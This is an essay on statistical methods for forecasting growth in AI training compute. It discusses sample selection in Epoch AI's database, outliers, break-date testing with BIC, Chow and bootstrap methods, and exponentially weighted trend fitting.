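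However, every version of the running top group has the same weakness in its early years. If only the models in Epoch AI's current table are ranked, all 18 from 2010 to 2012 would have been in the top ten when they came out, because there were so few others, compared with only 5 of the 22 from 2025. The series therefore starts close to the average and ends near the top, which makes growth look too fast. The effect is strongest at the beginning, so it may also account for some of the apparent slowdown around 2018. Starting the ranking several years before the fit would help, but the database has few models from before 2010.

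### How two AlphaGo systems bend the trend

According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models above 10²³ FLOP. They used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model.

The effect of these two systems depends on the trend the forecaster fits. They fall near the middle of the period from 2010 to May 2024, so Epoch AI's single growth rate for frontier models is the same with or without them. If the fit allows the growth rate to change around 2018, including them lowers the later rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Over five years, that reduces the projected growth from 1,300-fold to 390-fold.

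Among record-setters, the two systems also determine which other models count. Sevilla and colleagues had seven record-setters from 2016 to 2022 with the AlphaGo pair and nine without it. Removing the pair turns four later models into record-setters: AlphaZero, Megatron-BERT, AlphaStar and GPT-3. The doubling time shortens from 8.5 to 7.5 months, and the share of variation that the line explains rises from 66 to 93 per cent. (The text of the paper gives a doubling time of one year with the pair included, but its table gives 8.5 months.)

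Epoch AI left the two systems out mainly because they relied heavily on simulated games, but other game-playing systems do too. A rule that excluded every system with this reliance, or left simulated games out of every compute estimate, would be easier to defend than removing two systems by name.

Revised estimates have made the problem much smaller. In Epoch AI's current table, AlphaGo Master, at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would rank tenth among the models released up to then, and AlphaGo Zero fifth. Both are now below an earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, which is listed at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A forecaster should check how the database counts simulated games before deciding whether any of these systems is an outlier.

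### Language models catching up with the frontier

From June 2017 to May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year (7.4 to 12.2), more than twice the rate for notable models as a whole. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth mainly to language models catching up with the largest AI systems. They started well below those systems, grew quickly as the field became popular, and reached the frontier at about the time of GPT-3 in 2020.

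The ten largest language models are consistent with this explanation. A single trend over the whole period gives growth of 10.0-fold a year, but a trend that slows around June 2020 to 5.0-fold a year fits better. The interval for the later rate is wide, at 3.1 to 7.3, and a version that also allows a jump in level gives 6.7-fold. More recent data support the 5.0-fold estimate, and Epoch AI now gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 for annual growth since 2020.

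A field can grow faster than the frontier only while it is catching up. Once the largest language models are also the largest models of any kind, they grow at the same rate as the frontier. Extending the 9.5-fold rate beyond 2020 would treat temporary catch-up growth as permanent.

The starting date makes the catch-up look more dramatic. Epoch AI began the series with the Transformer because it had only 21 earlier estimates for notable language models. This excludes Google's Neural Machine Translation system of September 2016, which used about 900 times as much compute as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's table. No language model in the table used more compute than that system until RoBERTa in July 2019. Compute grew 36-fold a year from the Transformer to GPT-3, but only 2.9-fold a year from the translation system to GPT-3. Neither pair of models is a sensible basis for a forecast,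 but growth rates in a new field can depend heavily on where the series begins.

The early part of the series also contains many small academic models. Of the 26 language models in the table from June 2017 to the end of 2018, 12 used less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. By 2024, models that small had disappeared from the table. These small models lower the start of the trend for the whole group, but they cannot explain all of its rapid growth, because the compute used by the ten largest language models grew just as fast.

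### Yearly medians when the list changes

The same problem can produce implausible growth rates from one year to the next. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) wanted to forecast the compute countries would need to train successive generations of frontier models. They used notable models instead of frontier models to get a larger sample, and calculated growth from yearly medians.

| Training compute of notable models | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023 to 2024 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 |
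|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 48-fold | 1.35-fold |
| Mean (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Maximum (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.76-fold | 13-fold |
| Number of models | 65 | 48 | 37 | | |

The median rose sharply in the year when the maximum fell, then barely changed while the maximum rose 13-fold. Clancy and Naugle attributed the 48-fold increase to the arrival and rapid evolution of large language models. They based their estimate of future growth on the rate of 1.35-fold a year, at which compute grows only 4.5-fold in five years. They also warned that using notable models might make their estimates too low.

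A change in which models are listed explains the jump better. In Epoch AI's table, 36 of the 64 models from 2023 used less than 10²³ FLOP, compared with 8 of 54 in 2024 and 2 of 22 in 2025. The table's median grows 44-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.3-fold from 2024 to 2025, close to the published figures. Without the models below 10²³ FLOP, growth from 2023 to 2024 drops to about 6-fold.

The rules for notability are a likely cause of the scarcity of small models in the 2024 data, since developers almost certainly didn't stop training them. Epoch AI's citation threshold was 1,000 in 2024 and had risen to 5,000 by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. A model could also qualify if it cost more to train than $1 million or 1 per cent of the most expensive model's cost, whichever was higher.

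Both changes favour large models in recent years. A new model has had little time to collect 5,000 citations, but an expensive one can qualify immediately. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so models trained with far less compute would rarely pass the cost test. Compute now partly determines which models count as notable, which can make growth in notable models' compute look faster than it is.

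A fixed minimum such as 10²³ FLOP helps count how many models a regulation would cover, but it distorts growth rates in the other direction. Suppose log compute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one OOM. If typical compute rises tenfold, from a tenth of the minimum to the minimum, the average log compute of the models above the minimum rises by only 0.27 OOM, or 1.9-fold, because many more models pass the minimum and most of the added ones are only just above it. The 6-fold figure is therefore useful as a test of the median, but not as an estimate of growth.

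### Checks for a shifting population

The simplest check is to count the models in each year by field and size before fitting anything. A sudden change in those counts is a reason to check whether the inclusion rules or the search method changed. For example, Rahman and colleagues found many unfamiliar large models when they began searching Chinese-language media, which raised the number of known models without changing how many existed.

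Measuring growth at several points in the distribution also helps. If the same kinds of models enter the list each year, the median, mean and upper end should grow at similar rates over a few years. In the data Clancy and Naugle used, annual growth from 2023 to 2025 was 8.0-fold for the median, 4.4-fold for the mean and 3.2-fold for the maximum. With a gap that wide, the fitted rate depends heavily on which models are in the list.

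Fitting each field separately shows whether the mix of fields affects the overall trend. From 2009 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 6.0 months for vision, 4.8 for language and 6.8 for a group of smaller fields. The doubling time for all models was 5.6 months, which falls within this range, so a shift between fields is unlikely to have produced the overall rate. Games had a central estimate of 4.5 months, but the interval was so wide that their compute could have been shrinking. A single regression can make a similar check by giving each field its own level and all fields a common slope. If that slope differs much from the one fitted without separate levels, the mix is affecting the trend.

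Forecasters should also apply one set of rules to the whole period and keep a dated copy of the data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not mention the new citation threshold or the revised AlphaGo figures, so anyone who downloads the database at two different times may get different growth rates without knowing why. Forecasters can separate the effect of revised estimates from the effect of added systems by refitting the old list with the new estimates and then fitting the new list.

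Models without compute estimates need a separate check because they drop out of the fit. Epoch AI's table has no entry for GPT-5, although the table runs past the model's release in August 2025. Some estimates for other closed models are based on benchmark scores, and Epoch AI labels these so users can filter them out. Removing them may exclude much of the recent frontier, so the forecaster should fit the trend with and without them and report both rates.

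## Finding and testing the date at which a trend changed

After choosing the systems, a forecaster who suspects that growth changed has to decide when it did and how good the evidence is. The largest change on record came with the era of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21.3 months from 1952 to 2009 and 5.6 months from 2010 to early 2022.

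### 2010 or 2012

The usual starting point for the deep learning era is AlexNet, in September 2012. Its developers trained a large network on GPUs, and it easily beat older methods on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because earlier systems already had some or all of these features. Researchers were training image-recognition networks on GPUs by 2006, and by 2009 one group had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million adjustable weights. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues built networks about as deep as AlexNet and greatly improved on the best results in recognising handwritten digits. Deng, Yu and Hinton ran a 2009 workshop where they argued that speech recognition needed deep networks, and most speech researchers seem to have agreed by early 2012, months before AlexNet.

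This evidence shows when the methods changed. The compute data are less informative, because they show no obvious jump in either 2010 or 2012. Moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the later era's doubling time. It affects the earlier era more, because that era has just 19 models. Adding the seven from 2010 and 2011 shortens its doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months.

If growth sped up without a jump in level, the fitted lines for the two eras should meet at the date of the change. Dividing the data at 2010 puts the start of the later line at about five times the level where the earlier one ends, and dividing at 2012 widens the gap to about 33-fold. The lines cross in about mid-2008 in both cases, which favours 2010 over 2012 as the boundary. The crossing dates are rough, though, because a fivefold error in the final level of the pre-2010 line would move its crossing by a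 year and a half.

### What the years before 2010 can contribute

Whether the break date is 2010 or 2012 hardly affects a forecast made now, but including the older models in a single trend line would. Suppose the 19 early models are spread evenly over 58 years and the 98 later ones over 12. One line through all 117 would have a doubling time of about 13.5 months, more than twice the recent figure. The early models make up only 16 per cent of the data, but they strongly affect the slope because they lie decades away from the average date.

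Data from before 2010 are more useful for forecasting a scenario with flat budgets than for estimating the current slope. AI compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law in that period, as one would expect if researchers' budgets stayed about the same while chips improved. If spending on training stops rising, growth may fall back towards the pace of hardware improvement, and the pre-2010 data are the only long record of AI compute growing that slowly.

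### Four candidate trends

Epoch AI compared four descriptions of growth since 2010. Below, y is the logarithm of compute, t is the date and τ is the date of the break.

| Trend | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential | y = a + bt | Growth is constant |
| Change of slope | y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) | Growth changes at τ, and the two lines meet there |
| Jump | y = a₁ + b₁t before τ, a₂ + b₂t after | Both level and growth can change at τ |
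| Hyperbolic | y = a − h × log₁₀(T − t) | Growth keeps speeding up and compute becomes infinite at date T |

Hyperbolic growth can't continue up to T, the date when the curve becomes infinite, but it could describe a long acceleration. Epoch AI raised this possibility because growth was so much faster after 2010 than before, but a rough calculation counts against it. A hyperbolic curve that matches the average growth rates of the two eras at their midpoints, 1981 and 2016, becomes infinite in 2028 and implies that compute was growing about 60-fold a year by the start of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language models were growing about 5-fold a year then.

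The choice between a break model that lets the level jump and one that forces the two lines to meet affects forecasts. If the level dropped but the model forces the lines to meet, the later line has to be flatter to make up for the drop. If the level didn't drop, allowing for a drop makes the estimate of the later growth rate less certain.

### Scoring the candidates

A more flexible trend always fits the existing data at least as well, so the forecaster needs a way to tell whether the improvement is worth the added complexity. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

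BIC = p × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here p is the number of quantities the forecaster estimates, n is the number of AI models, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted trend. A lower score is better. With 100 AI models, each added quantity has to raise ln L by more than 2.3 to lower the score.

Model selection should penalize a break date more than an ordinary coefficient, because the forecaster tries many dates and keeps the best. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, describe a version of BIC that penalizes a break date three times as heavily as a coefficient. They are surprised that applied researchers don't use it more.

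Cross-validation is a more direct check. It fits a trend to nine-tenths of the models and tests how well that trend predicts the remaining tenth. If a break only fits noise, the trend should predict the left-out models badly. However, those models generally come from the same years as the models used for fitting, so a low error doesn't show that the trend will forecast later years well.

The forecaster also has to set a minimum number of models on each side of a break. Epoch AI required ten. According to Boldea and Hall, econometricians usually require 15 per cent of the sample, which would be 50 of Epoch AI's 333 notable models. A higher minimum prevents a few unusual systems from determining the fit, but it also makes it impossible to find recent breaks, which matter most to a forecast.

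### Testing a date found by searching

The classic test for a break at a known date is the Chow test. The forecaster fits one line to all the data and then separate lines to the data before and after the date. If S is the sum of squared errors from each fit, the test statistic is:

F = [(S_all − S_before − S_after) / q] ÷ [(S_before + S_after) / (n − 2q)]

A straight line has two parameters, the intercept and the slope, so q is 2. A large F means two lines fit much better than one. If the forecaster chose the date in advance and growth never changed, q × F exceeds about 6 only 5 per cent of the time in a large sample.

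That threshold is too low if the forecaster searched for the date with the largest F, because every extra date is another chance for noise to look like a break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the largest statistic behaves when there is no break. The usual theory doesn't apply because the break date has no meaning if growth never changed. For two coefficients and a search that leaves out the first and last 15 per cent of the data, the corrected tables in Andrews (2003) give a 5 per cent threshold of 11.72, compared with 5.97 for a single date in the middle. Even the 10 per cent threshold for that search is 10.00, so a forecaster who used 5.97 would find a break in far more than one in ten series that had none.

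According to *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003), Andrews recommends leaving out 15 per cent of the data at each end when the forecaster has no information about the date of the change. Leaving out only 5 per cent at each end raises the threshold further, to 12.80.

These tables are only a rough guide for compute trends. They assume explanatory variables that don't trend, whereas the explanatory variable here is time itself. Requiring the lines to meet also changes the threshold, as Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain. The forecaster can instead calculate a threshold from the data with a bootstrap:

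1. Fit one line with no break and record each model's distance from it.
2. Make an artificial series by flipping the signs of those distances at random and adding them back to the line.
3. Search the artificial series for its best break, using the same rules as for the real one, and record the largest F.
4. Repeat many times. The real F is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 95 per cent of the artificial ones.

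Boldea and Hall recommend a bootstrap even where tables of critical values exist. Flipping the signs of the models' distances from the fitted trend keeps each distance at its own date, so the test still works if models scatter more widely in some years than in others.

Choosing the date from history avoids searching the data for it, but Boldea and Hall warn that a significant result may still reflect a change at some other date. A test at 2012 would probably be significant even if growth changed in 2009, so it could confirm that there were two eras without confirming that the second began in 2012. A forecaster who picks a date after looking at the chart has also searched the data.

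The growth rate may change more than once. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an efficient way to find several breaks together. The method calculates the error for every possible segment of the series, then finds the combination with the smallest total error. A series of 100 models has at most 5,050 segments, so this takes little time. To choose the number of breaks, the forecaster tests no breaks against one or more, then one against two, and so on. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1 per cent threshold for each test when allowing up to five breaks, which keeps the overall risk of a false break at about 5 per cent.

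Finding breaks one at a time works for many regressions, but Casini and Perron report that it can fail for a linear trend, so forecasters should search for all the breaks together. The standard Bai–Perron routine can't make the trend lines before and after a break meet, according to software documentation from Estima. A forecaster who uses it on compute data will therefore fit a jump at each break, perhaps without intending to.

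### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI fitted its four trends to notable models and to frontier models, which it defines as the running top ten. The table covers models released from 2010 to May 2024. A negative BIC difference means the trend scores better than a single exponential. The prediction error is the mean squared error in cross-validation.

| Data and trend | BIC difference | Prediction error | Latest growth a year | Break date (interval) |
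|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notable models** | | | | |
| One exponential | 0 | 3.27 | 4.1-fold | |
| Change of slope | +6.2 | 3.27 | 5.6-fold | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Jump | +9.5 | 3.28 | 4.6-fold | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 3.24 | | |
| **Frontier, without AlphaGo outliers** | | | | |
| One exponential | 0 | 0.53 | 5.3-fold | |
| Change of slope | −20.9 | 0.51 | 4.2-fold | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) |
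| Jump | −19.2 | 0.54 | 4.8-fold | Aug 2018 (Sept 2014 to June 2020) |
| Hyperbolic | +39.1 | 0.76 | | |
| **Frontier, with AlphaGo outliers** | | | | |
| One exponential | 0 | 0.74 | 5.3-fold | |
| Change of slope | −37.9 | 0.63 | 3.3-fold | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) |
| Jump | −44.2 | 0.60 | 4.4-fold | June 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) |
| Hyperbolic | +36.7 | 1.02 | | |

For notable models, adding a break at any date does not improve the BIC or clearly reduce the prediction error. The best break date could be almost any time in a ten-year period. A forecaster should use one exponential for this group.

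For frontier models, both kinds of break improve the BIC by a wide margin. Epoch AI prefers the fit that changes slope and excludes the AlphaGo systems. If the models are spread evenly over the period, this fit implies growth of about 6.3-fold a year before the break.

When the data include the AlphaGo systems, Epoch AI reports in its text that the best fit is a slowdown to 3.3-fold growth a year. But in its table, the model that lets the trend jump has a lower BIC and a lower prediction error, and it gives later growth of 4.4-fold a year. The 3.3-fold rate is therefore so low partly because the slowdown model forces its two lines to meet just after two extreme systems. Across the four break models, five-year growth ranges from about 400-fold to 2,600-fold.

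The evidence for a slowdown is weaker than the BIC suggests. Without the AlphaGo systems, the change of slope reduces the prediction error by only about 4 per cent. Epoch AI's figures imply a sample of about 96 models. If their scatter around the trend was constant over time, a BIC improvement of 20.9 would require the squared error within the sample to fall by more than a quarter. The search for a break date doesn't explain the mismatch, since counting the date as three parameters instead of one would still leave a BIC improvement of about 12.

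Epoch AI's BIC differences and significance levels agree only if allowing the slope to change adds three parameters to the fit. Two are the second slope and the break date, and the third probably allows the amount of scatter to differ between the two periods. If so, much of the BIC improvement may come from frontier models lying closer to the trend in later years, whether or not growth slowed. Defining frontier models as the top ten would itself narrow the scatter over time, because the early top ten included nearly every model in the database. Casini and Perron warn that a change in scatter can severely distort ordinary tests for a break.

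With equal scatter throughout, the comparison without the AlphaGo systems would probably be close to even. A slowdown is still plausible because the estimated growth after 2018 (3.6 to 4.9-fold) barely overlaps with the estimate for the whole period (4.9 to 5.7-fold). But the early top ten also makes early growth look too fast, so part of the difference may come from the top-ten definition.

### How precisely the data can date a break

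A change of slope is hard to date because its effect builds up slowly. If growth falls from 6.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year, compute is only 0.18 orders of magnitude below the old trend after one year. It takes four years for the gap to reach 0.7, the typical distance of a frontier model from the trend line. That is why the interval for the 2018 slowdown is nearly three years wide. (Epoch AI calls it an 80 per cent interval in one place and a 90 per cent interval in another.)

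Including the AlphaGo systems makes the interval much narrower, but this precision is misleading. The interval ends in January 2018, which is also the best estimate of the break date, a few months after AlphaGo Zero appeared. Resampling can show how consistently two extreme systems pull the estimated break to that date, but not whether growth across the field changed then. Casini and Perron report that standard formulas for the interval have a different weakness, giving ranges that are too narrow when the break is small.

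Uncertainty about the date of a break also makes the later growth rate less certain. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments and found a break in the trend in December 2025. With the break fixed at that date, the 95 per cent interval for the later doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months. When they searched for the date again in each bootstrap sample, the interval widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months, which is nearly 50 per cent wider on a log scale. Only 48 per cent of the samples gave the original date. A forecaster who finds a break by searching should repeat the search in every bootstrap sample, because otherwise the interval will leave out one of the main sources of error.

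### Weighing causes against fit

Knowing why growth changed can make up for imprecise data. The break around 2010 has strong support because papers and workshops date the new methods independently of compute trends, and because the change in growth was large.

Epoch AI attributes the 2018 change to the end of a "compute overhang", a period in which developers were catching up with existing hardware. It puts the end of the overhang at about 10²² FLOP, which is reasonable for the time. NVIDIA's V100, a leading chip from 2017, would take about 93 months to perform 10²² operations at one-third of its peak speed, so a developer would have needed roughly 100 of them to finish in a month. OpenAI had estimated that large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs.

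The growth of language models fits this explanation less well. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the largest ones began growing more slowly around June 2020, when GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 times the proposed threshold. Better chips and clusters may have raised the threshold by then, but an explanation with a movable threshold is harder to test. Epoch AI also proposed the overhang only after seeing the slowdown. Records showing that cluster sizes or spending changed pace around 2018 would be better evidence, because they wouldn't depend on the same compute estimates.

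Sevilla and colleagues had earlier suggested other reasons for slow growth among the largest models from 2016 to 2022. One was the global chip shortage. It began in 2020, after the whole interval for Epoch AI's preferred break, so it could have prolonged a slowdown but not started one. They also suggested limits on budgets and the difficulty of dividing a huge model among many chips, which is close to the overhang explanation. Finally, they suggested that companies had stopped disclosing some of their largest models, in which case the slowdown would be in the data rather than in the compute companies used.

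However, a convincing cause doesn't justify a break that the data don't support. Allowing a jump in the trend for notable language models puts the jump in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, with growth of 71-fold a year afterwards. A race set off by ChatGPT could explain this, but the BIC is 12.1 points worse than for a single exponential, and the prediction error rises from 2.96 to 3.22. The interval for the later growth rate runs from 3.9-fold to 9,773-fold a year.

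### Signs of an over-fitted break

For notable models, the later growth rate in the change-of-slope fit could be anywhere from 3.9-fold to 107,494-fold a year. An interval that wide usually means that the segment after the break is too short. The latest break dates in that fit leave only about seven months of data after the break. Ten notable models spread over seven months would give a slope with a standard error of about 3.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the absurd upper limit is unsurprising. Requiring more models or a minimum number of years after the break would rule out such fits.

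A break is also doubtful when BIC and cross-validation disagree about it. For Google DeepMind's top models, a change of slope improves the BIC by 26.1 and a jump improves it by 33.7, but the cross-validated prediction error rises from 1.37 with a single exponential to 1.42 with a change of slope and 1.50 with a jump. Epoch AI kept the single exponential for this group. The two kinds of break also move the estimate of recent growth in opposite directions, from 4.9-fold a year with no break to 3.5-fold with a change of slope and 5.2-fold with a jump.

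How often a break improves the BIC across bootstrap samples is a poor check on whether the break is real. For notable models, a trend with a change of slope had a better BIC than a single exponential in 42 per cent of samples, although its BIC was worse in the original data. Each sample contains some models two or more times, and the BIC treats the copies as independent evidence, which favours the more flexible trend.

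A forecaster who sees these signs can go back to fitting a single exponential and accept a wider range for future growth. If the older data still look doubtful, the forecaster can gradually reduce their weight with age, which doesn't require a break date.

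## Giving older observations exponentially less weight

A fixed start date gives full weight to a model released the day after it and none to a model released the day before. A forecaster who thinks data lose relevance gradually can instead reduce each model's weight as it ages. Exponential weights do this with one setting, the weight half-life, the age at which a model counts half as much as a new one.

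### Weighted least squares

For a half-life of h years, the weight of each model is:

w = 2^(−age / h)

With a three-year half-life, a three-year-old model has a weight of 0.5, a six-year-old model 0.25 and a twelve-year-old model 0.06. Weighted least squares multiplies each squared error by its weight and finds the line with the smallest total. The slope of that line is:

b = Σ w (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ w (t − t̄)²

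Here t is the release date, y is log compute, and t̄ and ȳ are their weighted averages.

A hard cut-off is a special case of this formula, with a weight of 1 for every model inside the window and 0 for every model outside it. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (Luxenberg and Boyd, 2024) describes rolling windows in the same way. Published studies of AI compute trends all appear to use cut-offs rather than exponential weights. For example, Epoch AI (2026) starts its trend for frontier language models in 2020, and the checks in Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth only vary the start year. Advice on half-lives therefore has to come from other fields and from calculation.

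Weighting leaves the forecaster with less information than the number of models suggests. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With a cut-off, the effective sample size is the number of models in the window. With exponential weights that have a half-life of h years, and ρ evenly spaced models a year, it approaches 2.9 × ρ × h as the series gets longer.

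### Brown's discounted least squares

Exponential weighting began in 1944, when Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, developed a model for tracking submarines and aiming depth charges with a mechanical computer (Gardner, 2006, *Exponential smoothing*). In the 1950s he adapted it to forecast demand for spare parts, and the Navy adopted it because it needed less stored data than a moving average. Each new average can be calculated from just the previous average and the newest observation.

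Brown's 1963 book extended the method to straight lines and other curves. His discounted least squares multiplies the squared error from j periods ago by βʲ, where β is between 0 and 1, so the weight halves every −log 2 / log β periods. Saving storage hardly matters for a few hundred AI models, and refitting the whole series is safer because researchers revise old compute estimates.

Brown suggested a β of 0.7 to 0.9, which gives a half-life of 1.9 to 6.6 periods, or about two to seven years with yearly data and two to seven months with monthly data. *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures* (Ledolter and Box, 1976) found no empirical or theoretical support for this range. It also proved that discounted least squares gives the best possible forecasts only for a narrow class of series, because a single β controls how fast both the level and the slope respond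 to new data.

One of their examples shows that discounting can't make up for a badly chosen curve. Brown fitted a quadratic curve to IBM's daily share price with a β of 0.9. His next-day forecasts had a mean squared error of 187, compared with 92 for a model that almost exactly repeated the latest price.

### Discount factors in dynamic linear models

West and Harrison's dynamic linear models treat the level and slope of a trend as quantities that can change in every period. The forecaster has to say how much they are likely to change, which is difficult to judge directly. *Discounting*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, explains their shortcut. If P is the variance of the level and slope carried forward from the last period, the model divides it by a discount factor δ before it takes in new data. This is the same as adding a drift variance of:

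W = P × (1 − δ) / δ

With δ = 0.9, the variance rises by 11 per cent each period, so the influence of old data gradually shifts to new data. The notes suggest values from 0.9 to 0.99. *Bayesian Statistics* (2009), another set of teaching notes, gives about 0.9 as typical for systems without abrupt changes and says that values below 0.8 produce very wide forecast ranges. For yearly data, a three-year half-life corresponds to a δ of 0.79, slightly below that threshold, and a one-year half-life to a δ of 0.5.

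A dynamic model also allows growth to keep drifting during the forecast period, whereas an ordinary weighted least squares interval assumes that growth stays constant. However, dividing by δ again for every future year makes the variance grow exponentially, so the Durham notes add the same W at each future step instead.

*Discount weighted estimation* (Ameen and Harrison, 1984) extended the approach from one discount factor to several. This could suit compute data, since a few exceptional systems can shift the level of a series quickly while the underlying growth rate changes slowly. A forecaster could discount old information about the level faster than old information about the growth rate.

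### An example from 2012 to 2024

Suppose there is one data point a year from 2012 to 2024, and compute grows by 0.84 OOM a year until 2018 and 0.62 OOM a year afterwards. We want to estimate the current rate of 0.62. The table shows the estimated slope without noise, then the typical error (bias and variance combined) when each point has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.7 OOM.

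| Weights | Slope (OOM a year) | Growth a year | Effective sample size | Typical error, noise of 0.3 | Typical error, noise of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.73 | 5.4-fold | 13 | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| Three-year half-life | 0.69 | 4.9-fold | 7.9 | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| One-year half-life | 0.63 | 4.3-fold | 3.0 | 0.083 | 0.193 |
| Only 2018 to 2024 | 0.62 | 4.2-fold | 7 | 0.057 | 0.132 |

A one-year half-life puts three-quarters of the weight on 2023 and 2024, so the slope depends heavily on two points. It looks almost ideal without noise, but with noise of 0.7 OOM, about the typical distance of a frontier model from its trend line, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 1.8-fold and 10-fold growth a year. An even shorter half-life approaches a line through the last two points. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark use that case to show that the variance becomes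 very large when a fit has as many parameters as observations.

When the noise is below about 0.43 OOM, using only data from 2018 onward gives a smaller typical error than the three-year half-life. Above that level, the half-life does better, even though it never removes the bias from the earlier years. The comparison favours the 2018 cut-off because it assumes that the forecaster knows exactly when growth changed.

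Effective sample size is a poor guide to the precision of a slope. The three-year half-life and the cut-off have similar effective sample sizes, 7.9 and 7, but the cut-off's slope has almost twice the standard error. With the half-life, old points have little weight but still help determine the slope because they are far from the average date.

Standard regression software can also give the wrong standard error. It usually takes a low weight to mean that an observation is noisy, whereas here it means that the observation is old. If the noise is the same in every year, the correct variance of the slope is:

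σ² × Σ w² (t − t̄)² / [Σ w (t − t̄)²]²

In the example, the usual software formula understates the standard error by about 10 per cent for a three-year half-life and 44 per cent for a one-year half-life.

### Old growth rates fade slowly

A fitted slope takes much longer than one half-life to forget an old growth rate. If growth changed d years ago, and the data are closely spaced and go back a long way, the old rate has a weight in the fitted slope of:

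(1 + 0.69 × d / h) × 2^(−d / h)

When the growth rate changes, the old rate still makes up 85 per cent of the fitted rate after one half-life, 60 per cent after two and 14 per cent after five. The new rate takes 2.4 half-lives to count as much as the old one, which is more than seven years with a three-year half-life.

The start date therefore still matters. In the example, the pre-2018 rate has a weight of only 31 per cent after two half-lives because the data begin in 2012. If yearly data at 0.84 OOM a year went back much further, the three-year half-life would give a slope of 0.74, a worse estimate than equal weights from 2012 give.

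Suppose the data go back to 1952, with growth of 0.17 OOM a year until 2010. The same half-life gives 0.64, close to the true current rate of 0.62. This match is luck, because the slow growth before 2010 happens to offset the fast growth from 2010 to 2018. With a different half-life or a further change in growth, the two would no longer offset each other.

For a long, evenly spaced series, a half-life of h years gives a slope as precise as a hard window of 5.2h years. A three-year half-life therefore matches the precision of a window of nearly 16 years, which is longer than the whole period from 2010 to 2024. Halving either the half-life or the window multiplies the variance of the slope by eight.

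Some rules of thumb base the half-life on the length of the data period. *Temporal Density Extrapolation using a Dynamic Basis Approach* (2019), which forecasts how probability distributions change, recommends half the training period because an unweighted fit works best in the middle of the period, while a forecast starts from the end. For 2012 to 2024, the rule gives a half-life of six years and a slope of 0.71, slightly below the equal-weight estimate.

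### Gradual drift and the best half-life

Exponential weights have their strongest justification when a trend drifts continually by small random steps, known as a random walk. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, worked this out for a series whose average drifts. If r is the standard deviation of the drift in each period divided by that of the noise, the best weights shrink by nearly the same factor with each period of age:

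γ = 1 + r²/2 − r × √(1 + r²/4)

With r = 0.1, the half-life is 6.9 periods, and with r = 0.2 it is 3.5. A shorter half-life is better when the trend drifts faster, because old data becomes outdated sooner, but noisier data requires a longer one because the forecaster has to average over more observations to see the trend.

The formula doesn't apply directly to a growth rate. The regression results in the paper assume explanatory variables that don't trend, but a compute trend uses time itself as the explanatory variable. For a slope that drifts as a random walk, balancing the error from drift against the error from noise gives approximately:

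h = 0.61 × √(σ / (q × √ρ))

Here σ is the scatter around the line, q is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the slope, and ρ is the number of systems a year. With a scatter of one OOM and ten systems a year, the half-life is 3.4 years if q is 0.01 OOM and 1.7 years if q is 0.04 OOM. Quadrupling q only halves the half-life, so a rough estimate of q may be good enough.

Even a rough estimate is hard to get for AI compute, because there are few reliable changes in growth to learn from. Forecasters can instead choose the half-life that would have given the smallest errors on later data. Pesaran and Pick (2008) found that the accuracy of exponentially weighted forecasts depends critically on how fast the weights fall.

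### Abrupt breaks

When growth changes suddenly, smoothly falling weights are no longer ideal. Pesaran and colleagues show that, for a series with one known break, every observation before the break should have the same low weight and every observation after it the same higher weight. Under their assumptions, these weights always give a smaller expected error than discarding the earlier data, though the gain is small when the break is large.

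They calculated the gains for 100 observations whose average changes, just before the last five, by one standard deviation of the noise. The best two-level weights reduce the mean squared forecast error by 39 per cent compared with equal weights, and using only the last five observations reduces it by 37 per cent. Applying their approach to exponential weights gives a reduction of 36 per cent with a half-life of 3.1 observations, but only 15 per cent with a half-life of 13.5. Their table gives about 8 per cent for the longer half-life, which doesn't match the weights they describe. In this case, choosing a suitable half-life matters far more than the exact shape of the weights.

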